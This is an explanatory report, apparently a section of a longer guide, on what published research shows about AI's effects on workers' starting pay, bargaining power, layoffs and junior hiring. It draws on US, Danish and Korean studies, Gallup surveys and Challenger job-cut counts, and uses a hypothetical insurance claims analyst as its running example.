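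Azar and colleagues provide better evidence for a similar conclusion. They studied industries such as finance, information and professional services, and compared occupations across the full range of exposure instead of using a single cut-off. In official wage data for 2025, median hourly pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9 per cent behind pay in those at the 10th. In Revelio's data, starting pay had fallen behind by 10.8 per cent by mid-2026, and advertised pay by 8.7 per cent. Starting pay should move first, because employers can change an offer to a new hire more easily than an existing employee's salary.

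The gap was 7.5 per cent for junior positions, 3.2 per cent for mid-level ones, and too small to distinguish from zero for senior ones. Junior staff over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties, so the effect seems to depend more on rank than on age.

Azar and colleagues tried to rule out other causes, such as rising interest rates, the shift to remote work and trouble at particular firms. The pay gap remained in every check, although its size varied. In the official data, for example, the average gap for 2023 to 2025 shrinks from about 4.6 to 1.3 per cent without the weights that make exposed and unexposed occupations more alike. Exposure is also a poor guide to actual use, and pay in exposed occupations fell only relative to other jobs.

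These scores also combine automating and complementary uses of AI, which may push pay in opposite directions. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) separates the two.

### How AI users can gain on colleagues and still lose

The premium for AI skills and the fall in starting pay can both be real. Suppose a new analyst would have been offered $60,000 if starting pay had kept up with pay in the least exposed jobs. A shortfall of 10.8 per cent reduces the offer to about $53,500, and an 8.5 per cent premium for AI skills raises it to about $58,000. She earns about $4,500 more than a colleague without AI skills, but about $2,000 less than if starting pay had kept up.

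Choudary argued that AI could lower pay by making expert skills common, and Azar and colleagues found lower starting pay where more workers listed AI skills. They estimate that when the share of a firm's staff in one occupation who list AI skills rises from 10 to 30 per cent, starting pay is about 3 per cent lower. They caution that pay might affect who lists the skills, so this isn't firm evidence that the spread of AI skills lowers pay.

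The Danish study shows neither a pay premium nor a fall in pay. Its data end earlier and come from a country where unions negotiate much of the pay, and it follows all workers instead of new hires. It is more useful for understanding what happened to people who already had a job, while the US evidence on new hires is a better guide to what a graduate will face in 2026.

### Where the saved time goes

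In the Danish survey, 85 per cent of users said they had moved at least some of the time they saved to other job tasks. About 30 per cent spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10 per cent took longer breaks or more leisure. (People could give more than one answer.)

Korean workers seem to have done something quite different, since Suh and Oh concluded that they mostly kept the saved time as slack.

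The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish survey asked workers what they did with their time and the Korean survey asked how much they produced. An analyst who spent a free afternoon tidying old claim files would be doing another job task, but neither she nor her manager would count it as output. People may also be reluctant to tell a survey that they used free time at work to rest.

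The Korean output figures may also be unreliable. More than a third of users said they now produce less than before they used AI. Some blamed their lack of practice with it. Others may have counted only the work they did themselves, so their output would appear to fall as they handed more work to AI.

Some of the saved time also goes to work that AI created. Among the new AI-related tasks Danish workers described, about 35 per cent involved checking AI's output or its compliance with rules, and 26 per cent involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a policy for its use. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI, mostly dealing with pupils who used chatbots. Schools are unlikely to pay teachers more for detecting AI-written homework.

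### Easier work instead of higher pay

Workers may also accept the same pay because AI makes the job more pleasant, which Humlum and Vestergaard suggest as one possible explanation for their result. In Korea, people who saved time with AI tended to be more satisfied with their jobs even if they produced no more.

Makridis followed the same US employees over time, including some who changed employers, to test how AI use relates to well-being. He measured engagement, burnout and job satisfaction, but not pay. Among people who changed employers, frequent AI use was associated with more burnout if the new employer had no clear plan for AI. The increase was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average employee to about the 61st percentile for burnout. Nearly all of the increase disappeared if the new employer had a clear plan.

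AI use probably makes up for the lack of a raise in only some workplaces. An analyst whose manager gives her a chatbot without instructions may end up with the same salary and a more exhausting job.

### Salary bands and bargaining power

Many employers set salaries within a fixed band for each job title and decide the total for raises before they know what each worker has accomplished. If an analyst at the top of her band becomes much more productive, her manager may be unable to raise her pay.

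But pay bands can't be the main reason that Danish users gained nothing. National agreements set teachers' pay, while software developers and marketing staff negotiate their own and reported some of the largest benefits from chatbots. If rigid pay were the obstacle, developers and marketers should have gained more than other users. Pay also varied for other reasons, with changes in earnings among similar workers typically differing by about 30 percentage points over the two years.

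Bargaining power explains more. In a standard model, a worker's pay depends on what another employer would offer, plus a share of the extra value that she creates where she is:

$$\text{pay} = \text{outside offer} + \beta \times (\text{value to employer} - \text{outside offer})$$

Here $\beta$ is the share she can bargain for of the difference between what her work is worth to the insurer and what another firm would pay her. Suppose those amounts are $74,000 and $54,000 a year, and $\beta$ is 0.3. Her pay is then $60,000. If AI makes her work worth 25 per cent more, or $92,500, her pay rises to $65,550 and the insurer keeps 70 per cent of the gain. If AI also makes her easier to replace, so that other firms offer only $46,000, her pay is $59,950, slightly less than she earned without AI.

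Azar and colleagues found signs that workers' outside offers have got worse. In highly exposed occupations, the rate at which workers moved straight to another employer fell by 29 per cent of its earlier level, relative to the least exposed occupations. These workers didn't become more likely to be out of work for long. Their decisions to leave also depended less on pay. Among the most exposed fifth, an employer that paid 1 per cent more used to lose about 5 per cent fewer people, but after ChatGPT's release it lost only about 3 per cent fewer. This lets employers hold pay down without losing many staff.

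The economists can't tell why. AI may have reduced demand for these workers, employers may have become pickier, or people may struggle to move into less exposed work. Payscale put voluntary turnover at 8 per cent, which suggests that few workers anywhere are leaving by choice.

Economic theory also predicts that a worker's pay depends on who paid for the skill. If the analyst learned to use an LLM in her own time, she could take that skill to any insurer, so her employer should have to pay for it. If the insurer bought the tool and trained her, it has a better claim to the gain. In Denmark, neither kind of user earned more. Humlum and Vestergaard find this surprising in both cases, and suggest that employers may be reluctant to reward the use of tools they haven't endorsed.

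The gain may also have gone to customers through lower prices, or it may be smaller than workers believe. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, found that output since 2020 grew faster in the US states and industries where more workers use AI. That is a correlation, and some of the growth came before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence that employers have a large gain to share.

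### The ratchet effect

Workers may also hide the gain if they expect it to lead to higher targets, as they did long before AI. In 1952 the sociologist Donald Roy described his time as a machine operator in a Chicago factory that paid by the piece. The men could often have earned more than $1.25 an hour, but they slowed down or stopped when they reached it because they expected management to cut the rate for any job that paid more. Economists found the same behaviour among Soviet factory managers, who avoided beating the plan by too much because the planners would raise next year's target.

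Martin Weitzman turned this into a model in 1980. Suppose that an employer pays a bonus $b$ for each unit of output above a target, and then raises the next target by a share $\lambda$ of the excess. If the worker discounts future income at a rate $r$ a year, one extra unit is really worth

$$\frac{b}{1 + \lambda / r}$$

Suppose the insurer pays $10 for every claim above target and raises next year's target by 30 per cent of the excess, and the analyst discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. One extra claim this year earns her $10, but it also raises her target by 0.3 claims next year, 0.21 the year after, and so on, which costs her future bonuses worth $7.50 today. The extra claim is worth $2.50 to her, a quarter of what the insurer thinks it is offering.

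AI makes this problem worse, because it can raise output suddenly and the manager can't easily see how much effort the extra work took. Roy's colleagues had a foreman who knew the machines, but in the Software Finder survey, only 6 per cent of workers thought their managers accurately understood how often staff use the AI tools they have been given.

Some workers go further than hiding output. In an April 2026 survey of 2,400 knowledge workers and executives, which Lichtenberg also reports, 29 per cent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans, for example by refusing to use the tools or deliberately producing poor work to make AI look ineffective. Of those who admitted it, 30 per cent mainly feared losing their jobs to AI. This isn't quite the ratchet effect, because they were worried about their jobs rather than their targets, but it also makes it harder for employers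 to find out what AI can do.

The Korean workers who kept their saved time may have been protecting themselves in this way or just enjoying the rest, but Suh and Oh didn't ask. They expect output to rise only once employers reward people for producing more instead of finishing sooner. An analyst on a fixed salary has even less reason to reveal her free afternoon than Roy's machine operators had to speed up, because she would get a higher target but no bonus.

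## Whether workers who use AI are laid off more often

Even if the analyst never gets a raise for using an LLM, it would still be worth a lot to her if it helped her keep her job. People who warn against relying on AI predict that she will be among the first laid off. The best evidence comes from a Gallup survey of more than 23,000 US workers in February 2026, including 660 who were unemployed because an employer had eliminated their job.

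The laid-off workers had used AI less than the people still in work. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, by James and Pendell, reports that 62 per cent of the laid-off were non-users (people who used AI once a year or less), compared with 50 per cent of employed workers. People who used AI at least a few times a week made up 22 per cent of the laid-off and 28 per cent of the employed. If non-users are half of the workforce, they were about 1.6 times as likely as everyone else to be in the laid-off group (0.62 / 0.38).

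The gap was much wider in technology. Gallup's statistical model put the chance of a layoff at 18 per cent for technology workers who used AI less than monthly and about 6 per cent for those who used it more often, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don't embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*. Technology workers made up 13 per cent of laid-off workers, or about 85 people. If half of them had used AI less than monthly, the margin of error on the threefold gap would run from about two to four and a half times, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

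### What Gallup allowed for

Gallup compared people of similar age and education in the same type of industry, and accounted for how long ago a layoff happened. The timing matters because AI use has spread quickly, so someone who lost a job in early 2025 had less time to start using AI than someone still working in 2026.

But Gallup did not adjust for a worker's role within the industry, how well they did the job, or whether they could have used AI to do it. Broad job type probably explains little of the gap across the whole workforce, since 37 per cent of laid-off workers had held technical or professional jobs, the same share as among all workers. Within a technology company, however, a worker's role could matter a great deal.

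Imagine a software company with 1,000 engineers and 250 recruiters and event staff. It stops hiring, so it cuts 24 per cent of the recruiters and event staff but only 4 per cent of the engineers, and pays no attention to who uses AI:

| Staff | AI use | People | Laid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | At least monthly | 900 | 36 |
| Engineers | Less often | 100 | 4 |
| Recruiters and event staff | At least monthly | 75 | 18 |
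| Recruiters and event staff | Less often | 175 | 42 |

In total, 54 of the 975 regular users (5.5 per cent) lose their jobs, compared with 46 of the 275 others (16.7 per cent). The others are laid off at about three times the rate, even though using AI does not protect anyone from being laid off.

Gallup doesn't seem to have adjusted for remote work, and this probably makes the gap between AI users and non-users look smaller than it is. Fully remote workers were 25 per cent of the laid-off but only 13 per cent of the employed, and people who can work remotely use AI more than others do. Among remote workers alone, non-users might therefore have fared even worse compared with users.

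### Why non-users might lose their jobs more often

Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, told The Spokesman-Review that AI may protect its users from layoffs by helping them get more done. This would fit the example of the 100 analysts, where the insurer saved more on salaries by dismissing the slower non-users.

Stronger workers may also be more likely to take up AI, and their employers would have kept them anyway. Danish chatbot users already earned more than similar colleagues when ChatGPT came out, so this probably explains some of the gap.

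Employers may lay off the teams that never got AI tools. An insurer that plans to close its Ohio office next year has no reason to buy chatbot subscriptions for the staff there. They would go without AI and then lose their jobs, both because of a decision unrelated to how they worked.

Some employers may penalise staff who refuse to use AI. Harter thinks companies might be counting how often workers prompt a chatbot, which he considers a mistake. Pinterest said it was also hiring "AI-proficient talent" when it announced in January that it would cut up to 15 per cent of its staff, according to an Associated Press story in Carrier Management (2026).

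AI users may also find new jobs sooner, and Gallup counted only laid-off people who were still out of work. Suppose employers lay off 100 AI users and 100 non-users from groups of equal size, and 70 of the users and 50 of the non-users find new jobs before the survey. Gallup would then count 30 users and 50 non-users, so non-users would seem 1.7 times as likely to be laid off, even though the risk was the same for both. That difference is enough to produce the gap across the whole workforce, but the gap in technology would require a much bigger difference in how quickly people find work.

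The explanations would leave different traces in employers' records:

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| AI use protects people | Teams that got the tool first, by lot, lose fewer people in the next round of cuts |
| Stronger workers take up AI | The gap disappears among people whose reviews were equally good before they used AI |
| Employers cut teams without AI tools | The gap disappears among members of the same team |
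| Employers penalise refusal | Among people with equal output, those who use AI least go first |
| AI users find new jobs sooner | The gap is smaller among everyone the employer laid off than among those still unemployed |

A single large company could test most of these with its own staff records. It would have little reason to publish the results, though, because the people it laid off might use them in court.

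The analyst's best choice depends on which explanation is right. If AI protects people by raising their output, she should learn to use it well. If employers penalise people for refusing to use it, she only needs to be seen using it. If her insurer is about to close her office, neither will help, and she should ask for a transfer.

### What workers and employers blame

When Gallup asked laid-off workers to describe the main reason for their layoff in their own words, 1 per cent (about seven people) named AI or automation. Most gave reasons such as restructuring or cost-cutting.

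US employers blamed AI for about 40 per cent of the job cuts they announced in May 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks announced cuts and the reasons employers give. The Spokesman-Review contrasts this figure with the 1 per cent.

That contrast is misleading because the two figures cover different periods. Four-fifths of the laid-off workers Gallup surveyed had lost their jobs in the previous year, so mostly in 2025. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers blamed AI for 54,694 of 1,170,821 announced cuts, or less than 5 per cent.

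The two figures also cover different layoffs. Challenger counts only the cuts that employers announce, which have averaged about 63,000 a month in 2026, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March alone. Employers have blamed AI for about 13,000 cuts a month this year, or 0.7 per cent of 1.9 million. The comparison is rough because the Bureau's figure includes people fired for misconduct. So even if every employer and worker gave the true reason, a survey of laid-off people might find only about one in a hundred who blamed AI.

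### The count of cuts that employers blame on AI

Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports Challenger's latest figures, for November 2026. CME Group published the April and May figures.

| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
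| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Challenger has counted 214,218 job cuts attributed to AI since it began tracking AI as a reason in 2023, and two-thirds of them came in 2026. AI's share of all cuts rose partly because the total fell by 41 per cent from 2025. Much of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92 per cent (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share this year would be about 12 per cent instead of 21.

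The monthly figures vary too much to measure what AI can do. They fell thirtyfold between May and October and rose again in November, but AI's ability to replace people did not fall and recover with them. The figures mostly depend on whether a few large companies announced cuts that month and how those companies explained them.

Procter & Gamble may account for much of November's rise. The company, which is based in Ohio, said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of these were Procter & Gamble's, cuts planned through 2030 could make up more than half of the month's AI total. Challenger also seems to file each cut under a single reason, so all of a company's cuts can be counted as AI cuts even if it gave several reasons.

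The November figures should still worry the analyst, because insurers announced 5,711 job cuts, more than in any other month on record, including during the 2008 financial crisis. Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that consumer brands and insurers were now linking AI to long-term plans for how they get work done, whereas earlier in the year mostly technology companies had done so.

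An insurer can also shrink by not replacing analysts who leave, and neither Challenger nor Gallup would count that as a layoff.

### Whether companies overstate AI's part

The best-known case is Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced cuts of more than 4,000 jobs, about 40 per cent of the total, leaving just under 6,000. He wrote that AI tools and smaller teams had changed how to run a company. The share price rose by more than 20 per cent in after-hours trading, according to *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* (Estrada, 2026). Block also reported strong results that day, which may explain part of the rise.

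Critics accused Block of "AI-washing", which the research firm Forrester defines as attributing "financially motivated cuts" to AI, LeadDev reports. *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People* (Small, 2026) reports that Block grew from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and that its shares had fallen by 40 per cent since early 2025. The layoffs and earlier reductions reversed about three-quarters of the growth in staff. Aaron Zamost, Block's head of communications until 2020, pointed out that the company had shrunk its policy team and cut diversity roles, which he called "standard prioritization and cost management", Gizmodo reports.

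Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that the company preferred one large cut to a series of smaller ones, partly to protect morale. She also acknowledged that the remaining staff would have more work in the near term. They would have had little extra work if AI had already been doing the jobs of 4,000 people, which suggests that Block made the cuts at least partly because of what it expected AI to do.

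A company that hired too many people has good reason to blame its layoffs on AI, because investors may punish it for admitting a mistake but reward it for seeming ahead of its rivals. Karan Girotra, a management professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that most of the gains from AI go to individual employees, who finish their work earlier, and that companies need time to reorganise before they can manage with fewer people. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, says there is no sign in the data of AI replacing workers in large numbers.

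But some companies play down AI's role. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff in June 2025 that he expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the corporate workforce. After Amazon cut 14,000 jobs that October, he blamed culture and too many layers of management, according to Fortune (2026). When it cut another 16,000 the following January, the company said AI was not the reason for "the vast majority" of them. Amazon sells AI services, which gives it a reason to credit AI for the cuts, but it also has a reason to avoid alarming its more than one million other employees.

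Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if it does none of the work. Amazon planned to spend more than $200 billion on data centres and other investments in 2026, 60 per cent more than the year before, and was looking for savings elsewhere. Andy Challenger said of the April figures that the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers. If an insurer dismissed the analyst to pay for its new AI system, she would have lost her job because of AI, even if no model could write her report.

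### What a laid-off worker can't know

If the analyst were laid off, she probably couldn't reliably report why. Suppose her team of twelve saves 42 hours a week with an LLM and the insurer decides that eleven analysts are enough. Her layoff letter will probably mention restructuring, and that is what she would tell Gallup. James and Pendell also say that answers such as restructuring may hide AI's influence on the decision.

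She could also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for a layoff that would have happened without it, if the insurer lost a big client but told investors that AI had made it more efficient.

The people who decide on layoffs may not know whether AI caused them either. Girotra thinks executives who order layoffs just need to cut costs and don't much care about the reason. If an insurer's finance chief tells every department to cut 10 per cent, and the claims department can manage this only because of its LLM, the order and the LLM both caused the layoffs. Estimating AI's share would require knowing what the insurer would have done without the LLM.

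### Heavy AI users who lost their jobs

Amazon laid off N. Lee Plumb in January after eight years at the company. He was his team's head of "AI enablement", and he told the Associated Press that only five people at the company used its AI coding tool, Kiro, more than he did or had reached more of its milestones. He also said managers got reports on staff who weren't using such tools. Plumb doubts that AI replaced him and thinks companies cut staff to impress investors. He was running for Congress at the time, promising to stop technology companies from replacing American workers with cheaper foreign ones, so he had his own reasons to criticise them.

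Block laid off Debbie O'Brien weeks after she joined to help software developers use AI agents. She worked on Goose, the company's own agent, and her team had automated tasks such as writing release notes. Block also laid off Ivan Ureña-Valdes, a data analyst who had worked there for four years, according to Briefly's *AI skills don't guarantee your job. Just ask these laid-off Block employees*. He had expected Block to cut people because of AI at some point, but not so soon. The 162 technology workers whom Expedia laid off in Seattle in January included machine-learning scientists.

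These cases show that AI skills don't guarantee anyone's job, but none of them shows that someone lost a job because of using AI. Plumb and O'Brien don't describe a manager who saw what the AI could do and decided they were no longer needed. Block cut two-fifths of its staff at once, and in a cut that size, whether someone keeps their job may depend more on what happens to their whole team than on how they work. Both also had jobs that involved spreading the use of AI, and a company may need fewer such people once most of its staff use it.

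Gallup's survey is better evidence than these anecdotes that frequent users can lose their jobs. If 22 per cent of the laid-off workers it surveyed were frequent users, that is about 145 people. It would be useful to ask them whether their employer gave their work to an AI tool or a colleague, or stopped doing it.

### What workers expect

Workers who use AI rate their chance of losing their job to it higher than other workers do. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), an NBER conference paper, reports a survey of about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers estimated their chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 25 per cent among people who use AI at work, 18 per cent among those who don't, and 20 per cent overall.

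Most workers are less worried than the averages suggest. Among non-users, 53 per cent put the chance below 5 per cent, as did 40 per cent of users, so a minority with high estimates pulls the averages up. People also answer such questions loosely. In a 2024 survey by the New York Fed, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 per cent, which implies about 24 per cent over two years. AI alone is unlikely to account for nearly all of that risk.

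Among AI users in similar occupations, those who used it for ten more hours a week put their risk of job loss 3.2 percentage points higher. Users with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming and designing technology, and less likely to use it for writing (33.9 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent of the less worried). Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who watch AI do the central part of their job conclude that it could replace them, while those who use it for drafts see it as help. The analyst, who uses an LLM mainly to draft a report, would probably be among the less worried.

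So far, layoffs haven't matched these fears. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations by the share of workers they would expect to use AI, and checked how often people in each became unemployed up to late 2025. Where expected use was 10 percentage points higher, the monthly rate of job loss rose by 0.14 points more, a difference they couldn't distinguish from zero. They conclude that they can rule out anything close to mass displacement. But their margin of error extends to 0.37 points, and only about 1.1 per cent of workers become unemployed in a typical month, so the results don't rule out a substantial increase of about a third.

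The users' fears and Gallup's findings can both be right, even though the people who worry most about AI were less likely to be laid off. Gallup compared workers with one another, while the fears are about what will happen to their jobs. An analyst who uses an LLM every day may be safer than a colleague who doesn't, and still be right to think that the insurer will soon need fewer analysts. The workers were also guessing about the period up to early 2028, when agents will probably be able to do more of the report, and of the rest of her job, than they could when Gallup ran its survey.

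## Whether firms and occupations that use AI employ fewer people

When an insurer shrinks by not replacing analysts who leave, its remaining analysts keep their jobs, but it hires fewer graduates. To find such losses, economists compare the number of people working in an occupation or at a firm with the number they would expect without AI.

The evidence on occupations and the evidence on firms seem to conflict. Young people's employment has weakened in occupations exposed to AI, but most studies of firms that adopt AI find that employment there has held steady or grown.

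### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much an LLM could help with each task.

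There was no sign of mass job loss at these firms. Employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared much worse in exposed occupations. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. So for every 100 young people who had exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall is

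$$1 - \frac{89}{110} \approx 19\%$$

A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Workers aged 35 to 49 show no such gap, since their employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 per cent, so the 19 per cent is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Some people who would have become junior analysts in 2022 are probably working in a warehouse or a hospital instead, and the figures don't measure whether they are better or worse off.

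Pay hardly changed, and among young people starting new jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure to AI and real base pay. Azar and colleagues had found that starting pay in exposed occupations was falling well behind, but they relied mostly on a database that estimates salaries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP's records of what employers pay, which are a better guide to base salaries but leave out bonuses, commissions and shares. Azar and colleagues also found a smaller shortfall in official wage data, so the effect on pay remains uncertain.

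### Fewer hires, not more departures

Since 2022, workers of every age have left their jobs less often, and among young people the rate of leaving fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Hiring also fell, and for young people it fell further in exposed occupations.

Suppose an insurer employs 100 people under 26, and in a normal year 30 leave and 30 join. If 25 leave and only 18 join next year, it will employ 93. Nobody has lost a job, and those already employed there are more likely to stay than before.

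Hiring has slowed across the US economy, and a general slowdown hurts people looking for their first job more than people who already have one. Exposed jobs also tend to require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, just when they would show up in these figures. Together, these could produce a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs even if AI had no effect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

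The evidence on departures isn't unanimous. Using California unemployment insurance claims, Hyman and colleagues found some signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

### Whether automating use costs more jobs

If AI caused the fall in employment, the fall should be largest where people use AI to replace work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude into those where the user hands over a task and those where the user works on it with the model. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank with age, to about 4 points for people in their late twenties and almost nothing for those over 40.

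Complementary use of AI was associated with about 2 points more employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49, with no clear difference among young workers.

This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a rise in interest rates or a worse class of graduates would not obviously affect occupations differently depending on how people use Claude. But the index describes use from 2025 onwards, after the gap had opened. A team that stopped hiring juniors in 2023 for other reasons might well have given the juniors' tasks to Claude later, which would produce the same pattern.

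Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from courses and manuals, and complements tacit knowledge, which they pick up on the job, such as which repair shop pads its invoices. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. In the payroll data, employment of experienced workers grew more in jobs that need more tacit knowledge, even after controlling for education. The link between codified knowledge and the loss of junior jobs disappears after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, so the evidence for that half of the explanation is weaker.

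### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and don't estimate what AI caused. Two of their own checks support that caution.

Before ChatGPT, employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI was already falling relative to the least exposed. It had risen by about 13 percentage points during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020, but by November 2022 it was back to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level. Since then it has fallen another 17 points. The economists argue that if the fall were only a reversal of the pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the old level.

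The pace of the decline makes it hard to blame AI for all of it. The relative position of these workers fell by about 5 points a year before ChatGPT came out and by slightly less than 5 points a year afterwards. Any switch to AI as the cause in late 2022 did not visibly change the pace.

Education matters even more. Allowing for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree shrinks the loss among young people in the most exposed occupations from about 18 points to 9. In a slightly different sample of firms, the loss shrinks from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Young graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic, and exposed occupations may suffer because they employ graduates. Alternatively, AI may replace exactly what people learn at college, in which case allowing for education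 removes part of AI's effect. The estimates with and without this adjustment are best read as the ends of a range.

Exposed jobs that few graduates do have also lost young workers, which suggests that education can't be the whole explanation.

Rising interest rates are another possible cause, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers which find that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between those two dates. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change the result in the payroll data. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices. When Brynjolfsson and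 colleagues also adjusted for shocks to individual firms, the fall became noticeable only in 2024, when the models were good enough to make AI a plausible cause.

ADP's clients are also larger than most firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points at these firms but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. But for professional, information and financial firms, the two sources almost agree, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. The payroll figures are therefore a poor guide to the whole economy but a fairly good one to the kind of employer that might hire a claims analyst.

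### The firms that spend most on AI

Exposure scores can't show which employers use AI. Ramp can come closer because it handles company cards and bills, so it sees what its customers pay AI companies. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched those payments for 21,559 US firms to staff numbers that Revelio Labs compiles from online profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

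Adopters were already growing faster than other firms before they adopted. So Kharazian and colleagues compared each one with firms that adopted later and at a similar level of spending, during the months before those firms did so. They did this separately for the third of adopters that spent most per employee and for the rest:

| | Lighter spenders | Heaviest spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
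| Average staff before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee per month | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in staff over two years | −0.6%, not significant | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level staff | −1.7%, not significant | +12.0% |
| Change in entry-level share of staff | −0.5 points | +1.1 points |

The firms that spent heavily on AI added employees in engineering, sales, administration and customer service, all areas that AI is expected to threaten. Kharazian and colleagues conclude that the results are inconsistent with predictions of broad job loss.

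The heavy spenders are small firms, however, with 27 employees on average. Before adopting AI, they had about 44,000 workers in total, while the lighter spenders had about 768,000. Around 95 per cent of the people at adopting firms therefore worked at firms where AI made no detectable difference to staff numbers. At those firms, the entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point, a small change in the direction the payroll data would suggest.

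AI probably didn't cause all of the growth at the heavy spenders either. A firm of 27 people that spends $33.67 a month on each of them pays about $900 a month. Eighteen months after adoption, such firms had grown by about 32 per cent relative to the comparison group, or eight or nine extra people. More likely, many of them were start-ups that raised money and used it both to buy AI tools and to hire. Comparing them with start-ups that adopted a year later doesn't solve the problem if those also raised their money a year later. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, against a tenth of firms that never adopted, and Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* points out that venture-backed companies are under pressure to grow anyway.

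There are also reasons to be cautious about the estimates. In 3 of the 11 months before adoption that Kharazian and colleagues checked, the heavy spenders' staff numbers already differed from those of the comparison group. The growth was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media. For heavy spenders in finance and insurance, the estimate was a 3 per cent fall, with a margin of error from a 17 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise, so it doesn't show whether staff numbers rose or fell at firms like the analyst's employer.

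Kharazian and colleagues advise young people choosing between similar firms to pick the one that uses AI. This may be good advice even if AI did not contribute to the firm's growth, because a growing company is a better place to start a career than a shrinking one.

Staff numbers also leave out freelancers, so a company can hire more employees while giving less work to freelancers. In earlier work summarised in the new paper, Stevens found that after ChatGPT came out, firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces cut that spending and took up AI more intensively. For every dollar less that they spent on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI.

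### Danish workplaces and junior hiring

Humlum and Vestergaard studied ordinary employers by linking a survey covering 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of their staff. They found the same fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but it was no larger in workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than in those that didn't. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also hired and lost people at the same rate as before, and hired the same kinds of people. This held even where the employer also supplied a chatbot and training.

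If AI had caused the fall in young people's jobs, one would expect the fall to be larger where employers encourage AI use. The Danish result is the strongest reason to doubt that AI explains much of the fall up to the end of 2024, when the records end. It provides little evidence about 2025 and 2026, when agents spread and the US gap continued to widen.

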